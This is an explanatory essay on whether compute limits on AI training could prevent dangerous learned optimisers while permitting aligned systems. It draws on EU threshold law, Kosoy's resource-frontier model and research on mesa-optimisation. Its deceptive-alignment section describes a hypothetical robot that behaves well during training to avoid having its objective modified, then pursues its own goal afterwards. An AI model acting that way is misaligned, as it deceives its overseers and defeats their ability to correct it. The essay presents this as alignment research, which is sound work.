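# Can training-compute limits stop dangerous learned optimisers while still permitting aligned AI?

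## What would a training-compute limit have to tell apart?

A training-compute limit forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Existing law does not go that far. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a likely source of "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but may continue the training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how regulators might govern AI models in use, every regime with a training-compute threshold likewise imposes obligations on developers who cross it instead of forbidding the training.

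One argument for an outright limit is that very large training runs might produce a system that pursues goals nobody chose for it and is capable enough to achieve them. If only enormous runs could produce such a system, a limit would prevent it. But a safe system of comparable ability might also need an enormous run, in which case the limit would prevent both.

### Counting operations

"Compute" can mean either computing hardware or the amount of work the hardware does. Training compute is an amount of work, the total number of operations in a training run. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second (FLOP/s), would be the car's speed.

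For a language model the total is easy to estimate. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, accordingly give the formula

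training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the short formula to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about five hundred times as much. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra compute needed for very long texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the short formula is off by about 6%.

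A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they actually reached. The European Commission uses it for an image generator whose developers reported 200,000 chip-hours of training. With chips that peak at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and run at half that speed, the result is roughly 10²³ FLOP. A regulator could calculate this from a data centre's records without seeing the model, its code or its data.

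### Why compute is easier to govern than algorithms or data

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. They argue that governments can control compute much more effectively than the other two because chips are physical objects. While one company uses a chip, nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect an unwelcome user. But once somebody publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

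Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The supply of such chips depends on very few companies. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML can build. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" for detectability, ease of excluding users, ease of measurement and supply chain concentration. They don't rate data or algorithms "high" on any of the four.

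Another advantage of compute is that a regulator can judge a training run before it starts, because developers decide in advance how much compute to use. Testing what a model can do requires a model that already exists. This difference matters a good deal if the aim is to prevent a certain kind of model from being built, and not merely from being sold.

All of this affects whether a government could enforce a limit, but whether the limit would restrict the right systems depends on what makes a system dangerous.

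### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the danger fairly exactly. It uses "optimiser" to mean a system that searches through a set of possibilities (actions, plans, settings) for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Neural network training fits this definition, because gradient descent, the usual method, searches through possible parameter values for those that give a low error. The paper calls this training process the base optimiser because it selects the model.

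Most things that an optimiser produces are not optimisers. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching. An image classifier generally doesn't either. A neural network could, however, contain a search of its own. It might predict the results of several plans and pick the one that leads to a preferred outcome, and gradient descent might arrive at such a network simply because planning helps with the task. The network would then be a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being Greek for "below", the counterpart of "meta"). Whether a network is a mesa-optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone do not show that it is one.

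Human evolution is the standard illustration. Natural selection acts as a base optimiser whose objective is, roughly, the spread of an organism's genes. It gave plants fixed responses that serve this objective, but it gave humans brains that make plans with different aims. Few people care how common their genes are, and many decide to have no children. Human brains also invented computers, for which nothing in evolutionary history had prepared them. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that one optimiser can produce another with different aims, but they concede that evolution is more complicated. The analogy does not include an estimate of how often, or at what scale, gradient descent would produce such an optimiser.

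### Misaligned and merely capable

Here, an AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals its makers intend. Alignment can fail in two ways. Outer alignment fails when the makers choose a training objective that does not capture what they want. Inner alignment fails when the objective is right but the learned optimiser ends up with a different one that scored equally well during training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner failure with a maze. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors are red. An agent that aims to reach a door and one that aims to reach something red would earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish between them. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to a door, or it may competently find its way to the red objects instead.

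The second agent navigates well but heads for red things, so better navigation would only take it to the wrong place sooner. An agent that got lost in the corridors would have a less serious capability problem, which more training would probably fix. Capability and alignment can therefore vary separately, and the serious worry is about systems that are very capable but poorly aligned.

A capable system can also do great harm without any misaligned goal, by doing what its users ask. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. Its users reversed its usual search to favour high toxicity, and in less than six hours they had tens of thousands of candidates. Much of the law and policy on compute addresses this kind of misuse as well as loss of control, and for misuse a measure of capability is at least a sensible place to start. It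 is not enough for learned optimisers, because an aligned system that a limit should permit may be just as capable as a dangerous one that it should prevent.

### Where the question arose

In December 2022, digital artists staged a mass protest against AI-generated images on the portfolio site ArtStation, and some people wanted to lobby for stricter copyright law. A few of those who feared an AI catastrophe saw the artists as useful allies, reasoning that the rules they wanted would slow the technology down, whatever their motives. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) had recently made the general case for doing so, on 22 December.

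Barnett (2022), in the LessWrong post *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, sympathised with many of Grace's arguments but objected to the alliance. His main point was that AI progress has several inputs, chiefly compute, data and algorithmic progress, and a law that blocks one leaves the others free to advance. Hence, he wrote, "the constraints on AI development shape the type of AI we get". Restricting compute leads to different AI from restricting data, and some types are easier to align than others. Barnett was thinking mostly of restrictions on training data. He also mentioned the risk of an overhang, meaning capability that builds up during a restriction and arrives all at once when the restriction ends, and he feared that a badly aimed law would be hard to replace.

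Not all commenters on the post thought the type of AI should matter so much. One argued that any strong restriction would clearly slow AI capabilities, while its effects on alignment are more speculative and probably weaker. Another suggested comparing how much harder a rule makes alignment research with how much harder it makes risky research. The first argument is convincing for mild restrictions, which change little besides the speed of the field. It is less convincing for a compute limit strict enough to determine which systems anyone can build, and such a limit should be judged by the second commenter's comparison.

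Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, applied this way of thinking to compute in her own comment on *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. She thinks today's algorithms lack some key ingredients of general intelligence, but that training might still produce a system that has them, much as evolution, which is not itself generally intelligent, produced people who are. That system would be a learned optimiser, and it would probably be misaligned whatever its developers had trained it to do. For instance, a model trained to imitate humans might do so only for as long as this served its own goals. Finding such a system by brute-force search would probably take vast amounts of compute and data, so a limit on either looks attractive.

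But Kosoy also argued that a limit could get in the way of aligned AI. She thought aligned AI would most likely come from a design with solid theoretical foundations, and that such a design might need more compute or data than an unaligned rival, for example because of its safeguards. She thought it quite possible that most restrictions do more good than harm, but called the overall conclusion uncertain.

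### Two errors, and what a FLOP count leaves out

A training-compute limit can be too lax to prevent the run that produces a dangerous learned optimiser, or so strict that nobody can train an aligned design even after researchers have worked out how to build one. The second error is worst when the limit still permits an unaligned system of equal power. Kosoy used three levels of resources to describe the range between these errors, and added that if governments gradually lifted a strict limit, this could lead into the worst part of that range.

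Critics of existing thresholds describe a similar pair of mistakes. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), on controls over AI in weapons, argues that a single compute threshold misses harmful systems below it and catches harmless ones above it. If the threshold only triggers duties, the developer of a harmless system has to do extra paperwork and testing, whereas a limit would prevent the system from being built at all.

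The FLOP count does not help to separate the cases. In the maze example, suppose one developer trains an agent with only red doors, while another trains an identical network for the same number of steps with doors of every colour. The first agent may learn to seek red things, a shortcut the second does not have. Both runs use the same number of FLOP because the formula includes only the size of the model and the amount of training, not what the training rewarded or what the model learned, and the hardware method records even less.

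A regulator couldn't easily fix this by leaving safety work out of the compute total. The European Commission excludes purely diagnostic work, such as evaluating a finished model or probing it for weaknesses. But Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety-oriented training techniques, because these are often hard to distinguish from techniques that raise capability, and frequently improve both safety and capability. If a limit followed that advice, an aligned system's total training compute, including its alignment training, would have to stay under the limit.

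Even supporters of compute thresholds tend to recommend them for a more modest purpose than limiting training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider training compute the most suitable metric available for selecting models for closer scrutiny, but they warn against using it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, as a limit would, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk.

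Advocates of limits can fairly argue that inspecting a finished model comes too late if the model is already dangerous, and that compute is one of the few things anyone can check before training. But a compute limit distinguishes training runs only by size, so it can stop a dangerous learned optimiser while permitting an equally capable aligned system only if the dangerous one needs more compute to train.

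## Is there a level of compute that permits aligned AI but not a dangerous learned optimiser?

Kosoy's comment on *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* contains a simple model of this question. It concerns transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Kosoy considered three ways to create TAI and called the resources that each one takes a frontier:

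- The mesa-resource frontier (MRF) is what it takes to reach TAI with roughly today's algorithms, by letting training discover the ingredients they lack. The result would be a learned optimiser.
- The direct-resource frontier (DRF) is what it takes once developers know all the key algorithms and make no attempt at alignment.
- The aligned-resource frontier (ARF) is what it takes to create TAI that is aligned.

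"Resources" covers at least compute and data, but the model is easiest to follow with compute alone.

All three frontiers refer to the same level of capability. Without that condition, ARF would be close to zero, because a program that does nothing is perfectly safe. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Will Petillo that such a program would not solve the problem, since somebody else could still build a dangerous AI. She wants aligned systems that can defend against dangerous ones, and she thinks this takes superhuman skill at modelling the world and making long-term plans.

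### Which frontier is highest?

DRF is the lowest of the three, and this follows almost entirely from the definitions. Each frontier is the cost of the cheapest method in some set:

DRF = the lowest cost among all methods that produce TAI

MRF = the lowest cost among methods that use only today's algorithms

ARF = the lowest cost among methods that produce aligned TAI

A developer who knows every key algorithm and does not care about alignment can use any method, including today's algorithms and the design an alignment researcher would pick. That developer never needs more compute than anyone else, so neither MRF nor ARF can be lower than DRF.

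Kosoy makes the stronger claim that MRF and ARF are both higher than DRF. She argues that MRF is higher because brute-force search takes a lot of compute. ARF is higher only if alignment requires extra compute, called the alignment overhead. Otherwise, ARF and DRF would be equal.

The definitions do not determine whether ARF or MRF is higher. Kosoy assumes that TAI created with today's algorithms is always unaligned, so no method belongs to both sets and neither minimum limits the other. MRF divided by DRF measures how much extra compute it takes to find the key algorithms by brute force, and ARF divided by DRF measures how much extra compute alignment takes. MRF is higher than ARF if the first ratio is larger. Kosoy guesses that it is, "by and large", but she doesn't estimate either ratio.

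### A limit between ARF and MRF

If her guess is right, there is an ideal limit that is at least ARF, so it permits aligned TAI, and below MRF, so it is too low for a learned optimiser.

The table shows which kinds of TAI would fit under four limits if DRF were 10²⁴ FLOP, ARF 10²⁵ and MRF 10²⁷. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Training-compute limit | Unaligned TAI, built directly (10²⁴) | Aligned TAI (10²⁵) | Learned optimiser (10²⁷) |
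|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | no | no | no |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | yes | no | no |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | yes | yes | no |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | yes | yes | yes |

A limit of 10²³ rules out both aligned and unaligned TAI. Kosoy counts this as a benefit because it gives more time, though the limit can't be permanent if aligned TAI is the goal. A limit of 3 × 10²⁴ lies in the DRF–ARF gap, the range in which developers have enough compute to train unaligned TAI but not aligned TAI. Although stricter than a limit of 10²⁶, it is more dangerous because it still permits unaligned TAI while ruling out the aligned TAI that 10²⁶ would allow.

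In this example, 10²⁶ is the kind of limit Kosoy has in mind. It is ten times ARF and a tenth of MRF, so regulators could misjudge either frontier by a factor of nearly ten and still get the result they wanted. A limit of 10²⁸ has no effect on any of the three.

A "yes" in the table means that the compute would be sufficient, even if nobody yet knows how to use it. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more compute than either DRF or ARF in the example. If the invented numbers were true, someone with the right algorithms could have used that much compute to produce aligned TAI. DRF and ARF could therefore be well below the size of today's training runs without anyone noticing.

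Now suppose that alignment takes much more compute, so that ARF is 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, while the other two frontiers stay where they were. No limit is then selective, because a limit of 10²⁶ permits only unaligned TAI that developers build directly, a limit of 3 × 10²⁷ also permits learned optimisers but still no aligned system, and a limit of 10²⁸ permits everything. The least bad choice would be to stay below 10²⁴, where nobody can create TAI, until researchers find a way to align it with less compute.

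So a limit of 10²⁶ can be ideal, or it can permit only unaligned TAI, depending on a number that nobody can yet measure. A regulator watching training runs under the limit could not tell the two cases apart until somebody built one of these systems.

### Limiting compute and data together

Kosoy also pointed out that ARF and MRF might intersect, because resources have more than one dimension. Suppose that an aligned design needs at least 10²⁷ FLOP and at least 10¹³ tokens of data, and that extra compute can't make up for missing data or the other way round. Suppose also that the learned-optimiser route is more flexible, and works with any combination in which FLOP multiplied by tokens comes to at least 10⁴¹. (These numbers are invented too, and have nothing to do with those in the table.)

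A compute limit of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would permit the aligned design, but it would not prevent a learned optimiser, because a developer with 10¹⁴ tokens could train one with 10²⁷ FLOP. A data limit of 2 × 10¹³ tokens would also fail on its own, because a developer with 10²⁸ FLOP would need only 10¹³ tokens. Both limits together would prevent a learned optimiser and still permit the aligned design, because the product of compute and data could be at most 4 × 10⁴⁰, less than half of what a learned optimiser requires.

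On a graph of compute against data, the frontiers for the aligned design and the learned optimiser cross. With 10²⁹ FLOP, a developer would need ten times as much data for the aligned design as for a learned optimiser. With 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the learned optimiser would need five times as much data as the aligned design. Which frontier is higher therefore depends on the mix of compute and data.

The joint limit works here because the two routes use compute and data differently. If the aligned design needed ten times as much of both as the learned optimiser, 10²⁸ FLOP and 10¹⁴ tokens, any pair of limits that permitted the aligned design would also permit the optimiser. A second limit can therefore help select the right systems, but it isn't guaranteed to.

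### The route that no limit can close

In Kosoy's model, any limit that permits aligned TAI must be at least as high as ARF, which is higher than DRF. A developer who knows the key algorithms can therefore build unaligned TAI without breaking the limit, though Kosoy does not spell this out in her comment. This is true whatever the exact values of ARF and DRF. It is also true of joint limits on compute and data, because a developer who ignores alignment can always use the same mix of compute and data as the aligned design and leave out the safeguards.

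Even the ideal limit can only prevent learned optimisers. It also doesn't put aligned and unaligned projects on an equal footing. In the first example, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would let an aligned project use ten times the minimum compute for its kind of system, while an unaligned project could use a hundred times the minimum for its own. The unaligned project could use the difference to make its system more capable. More organisations could also afford to attempt an unaligned system, because its minimum of 10²⁴ FLOP costs much less than the 10²⁵ FLOP needed for an aligned one.

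If Kosoy is right about today's algorithms, this route is closed for now because nobody knows the missing ingredients. A compute limit would help keep it closed only if discovering them took a lot of compute, and the evidence suggests that useful discoveries often take little. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett collected 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The experiments for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is less than a millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute, often because they were faster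 ways of doing the same calculation.

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if each research team could use no more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, an early language model. A cap of eight H100 chips per team gives a similar result. Both caps cover a team's experiments as well as its final training run, so they are probably far stricter than any limit that leaves room for aligned TAI.

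These figures leave out failed experiments, which may have used a great deal of compute, and later work to confirm that an innovation still helps at large scale. Among the innovations for which experimental compute could be measured, it also grew about 2.5-fold per year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 if this continued. Most importantly, his list consists of improvements to the current approach. Kosoy's missing ingredients might be discoveries of another kind, and the data don't show whether finding them would take more or less compute.

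A strict cap might even encourage the wrong discoveries. Barnett thinks it plausible that researchers who are short of compute would turn to innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful for systems that take little compute to train. In Kosoy's terms, they would be looking for the direct route. A general shortage of hardware could slow this research too, since new approaches would probably run on the same chips as the old ones and would also benefit from large experiments. But a limit on only the largest training runs would leave plenty of chips for research.

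Governments could try to restrict the research itself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, doubts that they could do this reliably for long. He gives the difficulty of verifying limits on algorithmic research as one reason why a pause of several decades would be hard to sustain. He also argues that a good system of restraint should stop dangerous projects, leave room for safety research and have some procedure for approving systems that are safe enough. A compute limit above ARF leaves room for the research but includes no approval procedure, so somebody would still have to examine the design and decide whether it was the aligned one.

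Developers who know the key algorithms might also decide not to use them. In an example from Carlsmith, one of two rival countries believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It has good reason to rush if it expects its rival to, but if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so it may well prefer to wait. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable without outside enforcement. But Carlsmith notes that a country that does not believe in the danger may rush whatever the other does. With a low DRF, many developers might all have to believe in the danger for restraint to hold.

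### Kosoy's conservative metastrategy

Kosoy's preferred alignment plan does not depend on a compute limit to close the direct route. She calls it the conservative metastrategy, where a metastrategy is a high-level approach to finding a solution in time. The first step is to stop, as far as possible, all work on AI capability outside the plan. Researchers then develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents until they can propose a method of alignment with high confidence. Next, they test the theory in experiments designed to do as little harm as possible if it is wrong. If the tests reveal problems, they go back to the theory. Otherwise they run more ambitious tests until they are ready to deploy an AI defence system.

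Kosoy wants researchers to order the theoretical problems so that results with direct uses for capability come as late as possible. If results leak anyway, others would usually still have to turn the theory into a working system. She contrasts this plan with what she takes to be the official plan of the more safety-conscious AI companies, which is to find an advance in capability, align the new system, test it, and repeat. Between finding the advance and aligning the system, the company has to keep a dangerous method secret. Kosoy doubts that companies can, because they share many technical details of their research, their employees move to other organisations, and non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce when a company may never learn of a breach.

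Kosoy's own research has a milder form of the same problem. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application she wrote for her research group, mentions that the theory might lead to new learning algorithms that compete with deep learning and have strong theoretical guarantees. It might also produce a formal account of how AI could improve itself. Results like these could make aligned TAI achievable, but anyone who obtained them might be able to use the algorithms without the guarantees. If good theory improves capability as well as alignment, careful ordering can postpone this risk but probably not remove it.

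The plan could also be too slow. Kosoy says the main way it might fail is that somebody outside the plan creates unaligned TAI before the defence system is ready. She says the theory still has a long way to go. When she applied for the funding, her group had two researchers and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. In the interview with Petillo, she thought AI capable of threatening human existence was still several decades away. If it is much closer, her first step, stopping other capability research, has to succeed almost completely. Some critics doubt that the kind of theory she wants is possible. She replies that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt at it before trying anything else.

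Carlsmith disagrees with Kosoy about how to use the extra time. He thinks restraint should mainly allow alignment research on actual AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. That would probably need a higher compute limit in the meantime than mathematics and small experiments would. Kosoy's plan can proceed under a limit below DRF until the theory is finished, and needs a limit above ARF only when there is an aligned system to train.

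Only the last step of her plan would protect against people who already know the key algorithms. A defence system might disable unaligned AI after someone builds it, or prevent anyone from building it. Either way, the system must exist first. With a limit between ARF and MRF, both sides have enough compute, so whoever completes the necessary algorithms first is likely to win, and the unaligned side has less to complete because it can skip alignment. The defender might also lose despite being first. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI capable of taking over the world with aligned AI of similar power that tries to stop it. It recommends several layers of defence but concludes that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, so a threat to human existence could remain even after researchers solve the technical problem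 of alignment.

### What else has to be true

A compute limit could still be worth having if it only prevented learned optimisers, since that may be the more urgent danger while the key algorithms are unknown. But even this depends on premises that Kosoy stated briefly or took for granted:

- Today's training methods, at a large enough scale, produce learned optimisers, and these are misaligned. If large runs could also produce aligned TAI, a limit below MRF might prevent the very systems it was supposed to protect.
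- Reaching TAI by brute force takes an enormous amount of compute, and will continue to do so for long enough to make a limit useful. Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, works against this.
- The alignment overhead is small enough to keep ARF below MRF.
- Governments can write a limit, perhaps on data as well as compute, whose exemptions do not let dangerous runs through, and can find out whether developers obey it.
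- If governments begin with a limit below DRF, they can later move it above ARF without a long period in which developers can afford only unaligned TAI.

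## Does large-scale training produce learned optimisers, and are they misaligned?

Kosoy's model assumes that a large enough training run with today's algorithms would produce a learned optimiser, and that this optimiser would be misaligned. Fairly good evidence suggests that ordinary training can produce some kind of internal search. It is less clear that scale is the main cause, and the claim that the result must be misaligned goes well beyond the evidence.

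Hubinger and colleagues describe the conditions under which training would favour a learned optimiser. Some concern the task, meaning the training data and objective, and others concern the base optimiser, in which they include the network's design. Their argument is theoretical, and they call it speculative. They don't discuss how a compute limit would affect each condition, but their reasoning usually suggests an answer.

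### Which tasks favour internal search?

Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few simple rules give perfect play, but chess has far too many positions for that. The best chess programs of 2019 relied on search procedures written by programmers. Hubinger and colleagues think a network that learned to play well without one would plausibly have to learn a similar procedure itself.

Their reason is that optimisation can happen either during training, which prepares a response to each situation in advance, or while the network is running, when it can search for a response to the current situation. If situations vary a lot, preparing responses in advance takes a lot of compute, because training has to cover every situation and a search only has to handle one.

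Hubinger and colleagues express this in a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of possible ways to act. The environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs completely different behaviour. Training provides P bits, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It takes f(x) of these bits to build a network that can add x bits of its own search in any situation, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. The total for each situation is

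(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose that f(x) = x², P = 100 and N = 10 (all invented for illustration). The best x is then 5. Building the search takes 25 bits, and the other 75, spread over 10 situations, provide 7.5 bits in each. Adding the 5 bits from search gives 12.5 bits per situation, compared with 10 for a network that does no searching. If N rises to 100, training without search provides only 1 bit per situation. The best choice is then to put all 100 bits into building the search, which gives an x of 10.

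More compute, by contrast, doesn't always raise the best x. If N stays at 10 and P rises from 100 to 10,000, the best x is still 5. The ideal x is the point at which one more bit of search would take N bits to build, and that point doesn't depend on P. Extra compute helps only when P is too small to build the ideal amount of search, as it was with 100 situations, where the ideal x of 50 would have taken 2,500 bits. In this model, then, compute limits how much search training can build, but how much is worth building depends on the variety of the data.

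Hubinger and colleagues admit that their model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". Real situations have much in common, for example, so training does not have to prepare for each one separately. Large models also tend to learn from more varied data than small ones, so the effects of size and variety are hard to separate in practice. But a compute limit would not stop a developer from training a small model on very diverse tasks.

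Search can also compress a complicated solution. A list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, but a program that solves any maze may be short. If training favours short solutions, it might produce the general program even though it used only one maze.

Training a network to predict people might have a similar effect. People choose between options with an aim in mind, so a network that predicts them well may have to represent such reasoning, and could then use the same machinery for its own choices. This applies to any model trained on human writing, whether or not its developers want it to plan.

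### Can training find it?

Training might fail to find a learned optimiser even if that optimiser would score very well. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, and each step has to improve the results, at least approximately. A partly formed search procedure may perform no better than none, in which case there may be no path of small improvements from simple rules to a working search. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability.

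A larger network can represent more algorithms, so it is more likely to have room for one that performs search. But it also has more room to memorise separate responses, which reduces the pressure to compress them. Hubinger and colleagues still expect greater capacity to make learned optimisers more likely overall.

The following table applies their arguments to compute and data. The entries are inferences, not measurements.

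| Condition that favours a learned optimiser | Effect of more training compute | Effect of more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Too many situations for fixed responses | Makes search affordable | Makes search more useful |
| Pressure to find a compact solution | May weaken it, if the network is larger | Strengthens it, if situations share a structure |
| A need to predict people | Little direct effect | Strengthens it, if people produced the data |
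| A network with room for a search | Strengthens it, if the network is larger | No direct effect |
| A gradual path from simple rules to search | Unclear | Unclear |
| Memory that lasts through a task | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |

A network with memory can carry out a longer search because it can store intermediate results. A penalty on running time instead favours responses prepared during training. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers spent vastly more compute on training a model than on running it, which also favoured prepared responses. Current agents write out long chains of reasoning as they work, which gives them a form of memory and more time to search. A limit on training compute does not restrict this memory or search time.

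### How the learned objective can differ

Training selects a network for its behaviour, not for the objective it uses to choose that behaviour. It can therefore select a network with any objective that leads to good results during training, including a poor substitute for the intended one.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. Later it finds that it can collect more by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant. A second robot's objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans only because its model of the world wrongly implies that cleaning destroys dirt. If that model became more accurate, the robot would stop cleaning, so a more capable system would behave worse even though its objective had not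 changed.

Pursuing a substitute objective can take less computation than pursuing the real one. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain is much quicker. Evolution has in effect done the calculation in advance by making children dislike pain, and training might similarly give a neural network substitute objectives that save it computation.

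Better data can remove some substitutes, as doors of several colours would in the maze example. But even data that identify the right objective may not be enough. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever a lamp lights up, which always happens ten seconds after the agent presses a button. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light. An agent that aims to light the lamp and one that aims to press the button will still behave identically, so training does not favour either.

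More compute might help as well as harm. A larger network can represent a complicated objective more accurately. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a learned optimiser might first become good at pursuing substitutes for the intended objective, and perhaps acquire the objective itself only later. If so, a compute limit could end training while the system was competent but still misaligned. This would be dangerous only if the system was already powerful.

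### Deceptive alignment

A misaligned system might also behave well because it understands training, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, training rewards a robot for going to corner A of a grid, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the other three. A robot that knew this would look perfectly aligned until training ended.

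This requires three things. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, or it would have nothing to gain by waiting. It must know that training is selecting it for some other objective, and have some idea what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does.

A more capable system is more likely to understand its training, and data about AI would make this easier. Greater scale could therefore help satisfy the last two conditions. Scale would not obviously give a system long-term objectives. Hubinger and colleagues think these would most plausibly come from tasks that require them, such as those where one attempt permanently affects the next.

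Hubinger and colleagues also argue that deception might persist. Once a system follows the training objective purely as a tactic, its real objective no longer affects its behaviour, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change. However, a deceptive system has to spend some of its computation looking for a chance to stop cooperating, and an aligned system does not. Training that rewards speed could therefore favour alignment, although the extra computation may be relatively small if the task is difficult. The argument does not establish how often training would produce deception, and they do not claim that it does.

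### Optimisation and planning inside real networks

The clearest evidence of learned optimisation comes from tiny networks. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters, which is known as in-context learning. One explanation is that the network runs a learning algorithm of its own while it reads the input. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald et al., 2023) showed that a single simplified transformer layer could do this with parameters set by hand. The paper also reported experiments linking the behaviour of trained transformers to similar algorithms.

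Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked whether training would find this solution by itself. They gave a one-layer network sequences in which each item is a fixed matrix W multiplied by the previous item. W is different in each sequence, so the network has to work it out from the items it has already seen. One way is to look for the W that gives the smallest total squared error:

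½ Σ ‖xᵢ₊₁ − W xᵢ‖²

They proved that, under a certain condition on the data, training produces a network that estimates W by taking one step of gradient descent on this error, then uses the estimate to predict the next item. The condition holds, for instance, if the numbers in the first item vary independently around zero.

Suppose the items are single numbers instead of vectors, as in the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, where W is −1. Starting from zero, one step of a suitable size sets the estimate of W to the average product of neighbouring items, which is −1, so the network correctly predicts 1. For the sequence 2, −2, 2, −2, the average product is −4, and the same step leads to a prediction of 8 instead of 2. A complete solution would adjust for the size of the numbers, but a single step of fixed size does not. Zheng and colleagues likewise prove that their learned optimiser fails to predict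 correctly when the first item comes from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve around zero).

The result also depends on specially chosen starting parameters, and without the condition on the data the network generally does not learn ordinary gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues list several other explanations of in-context learning, including that the model infers a hidden topic. So the proof shows that gradient descent can produce an optimiser, but not that large language models work the same way. The learned objective is also harmless, because it concerns errors in a short sequence rather than states of the world, and it serves the purpose of the training.

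Still, this optimiser needs only one layer. If learned optimisation can appear in such a small network, no realistic compute limit could prevent it altogether. Kosoy's mesa-resource frontier must therefore refer to the compute at which learned optimisers become powerful enough to be transformative.

Researchers have also found networks that plan. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network had no built-in search procedure, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity where it would later move and where it would push the boxes. When they altered these internal plans, its behaviour changed accordingly. The plans developed over several steps of internal computation, in a process that resembled a search forwards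 from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found a simpler kind of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model represented possible words for the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyming word.

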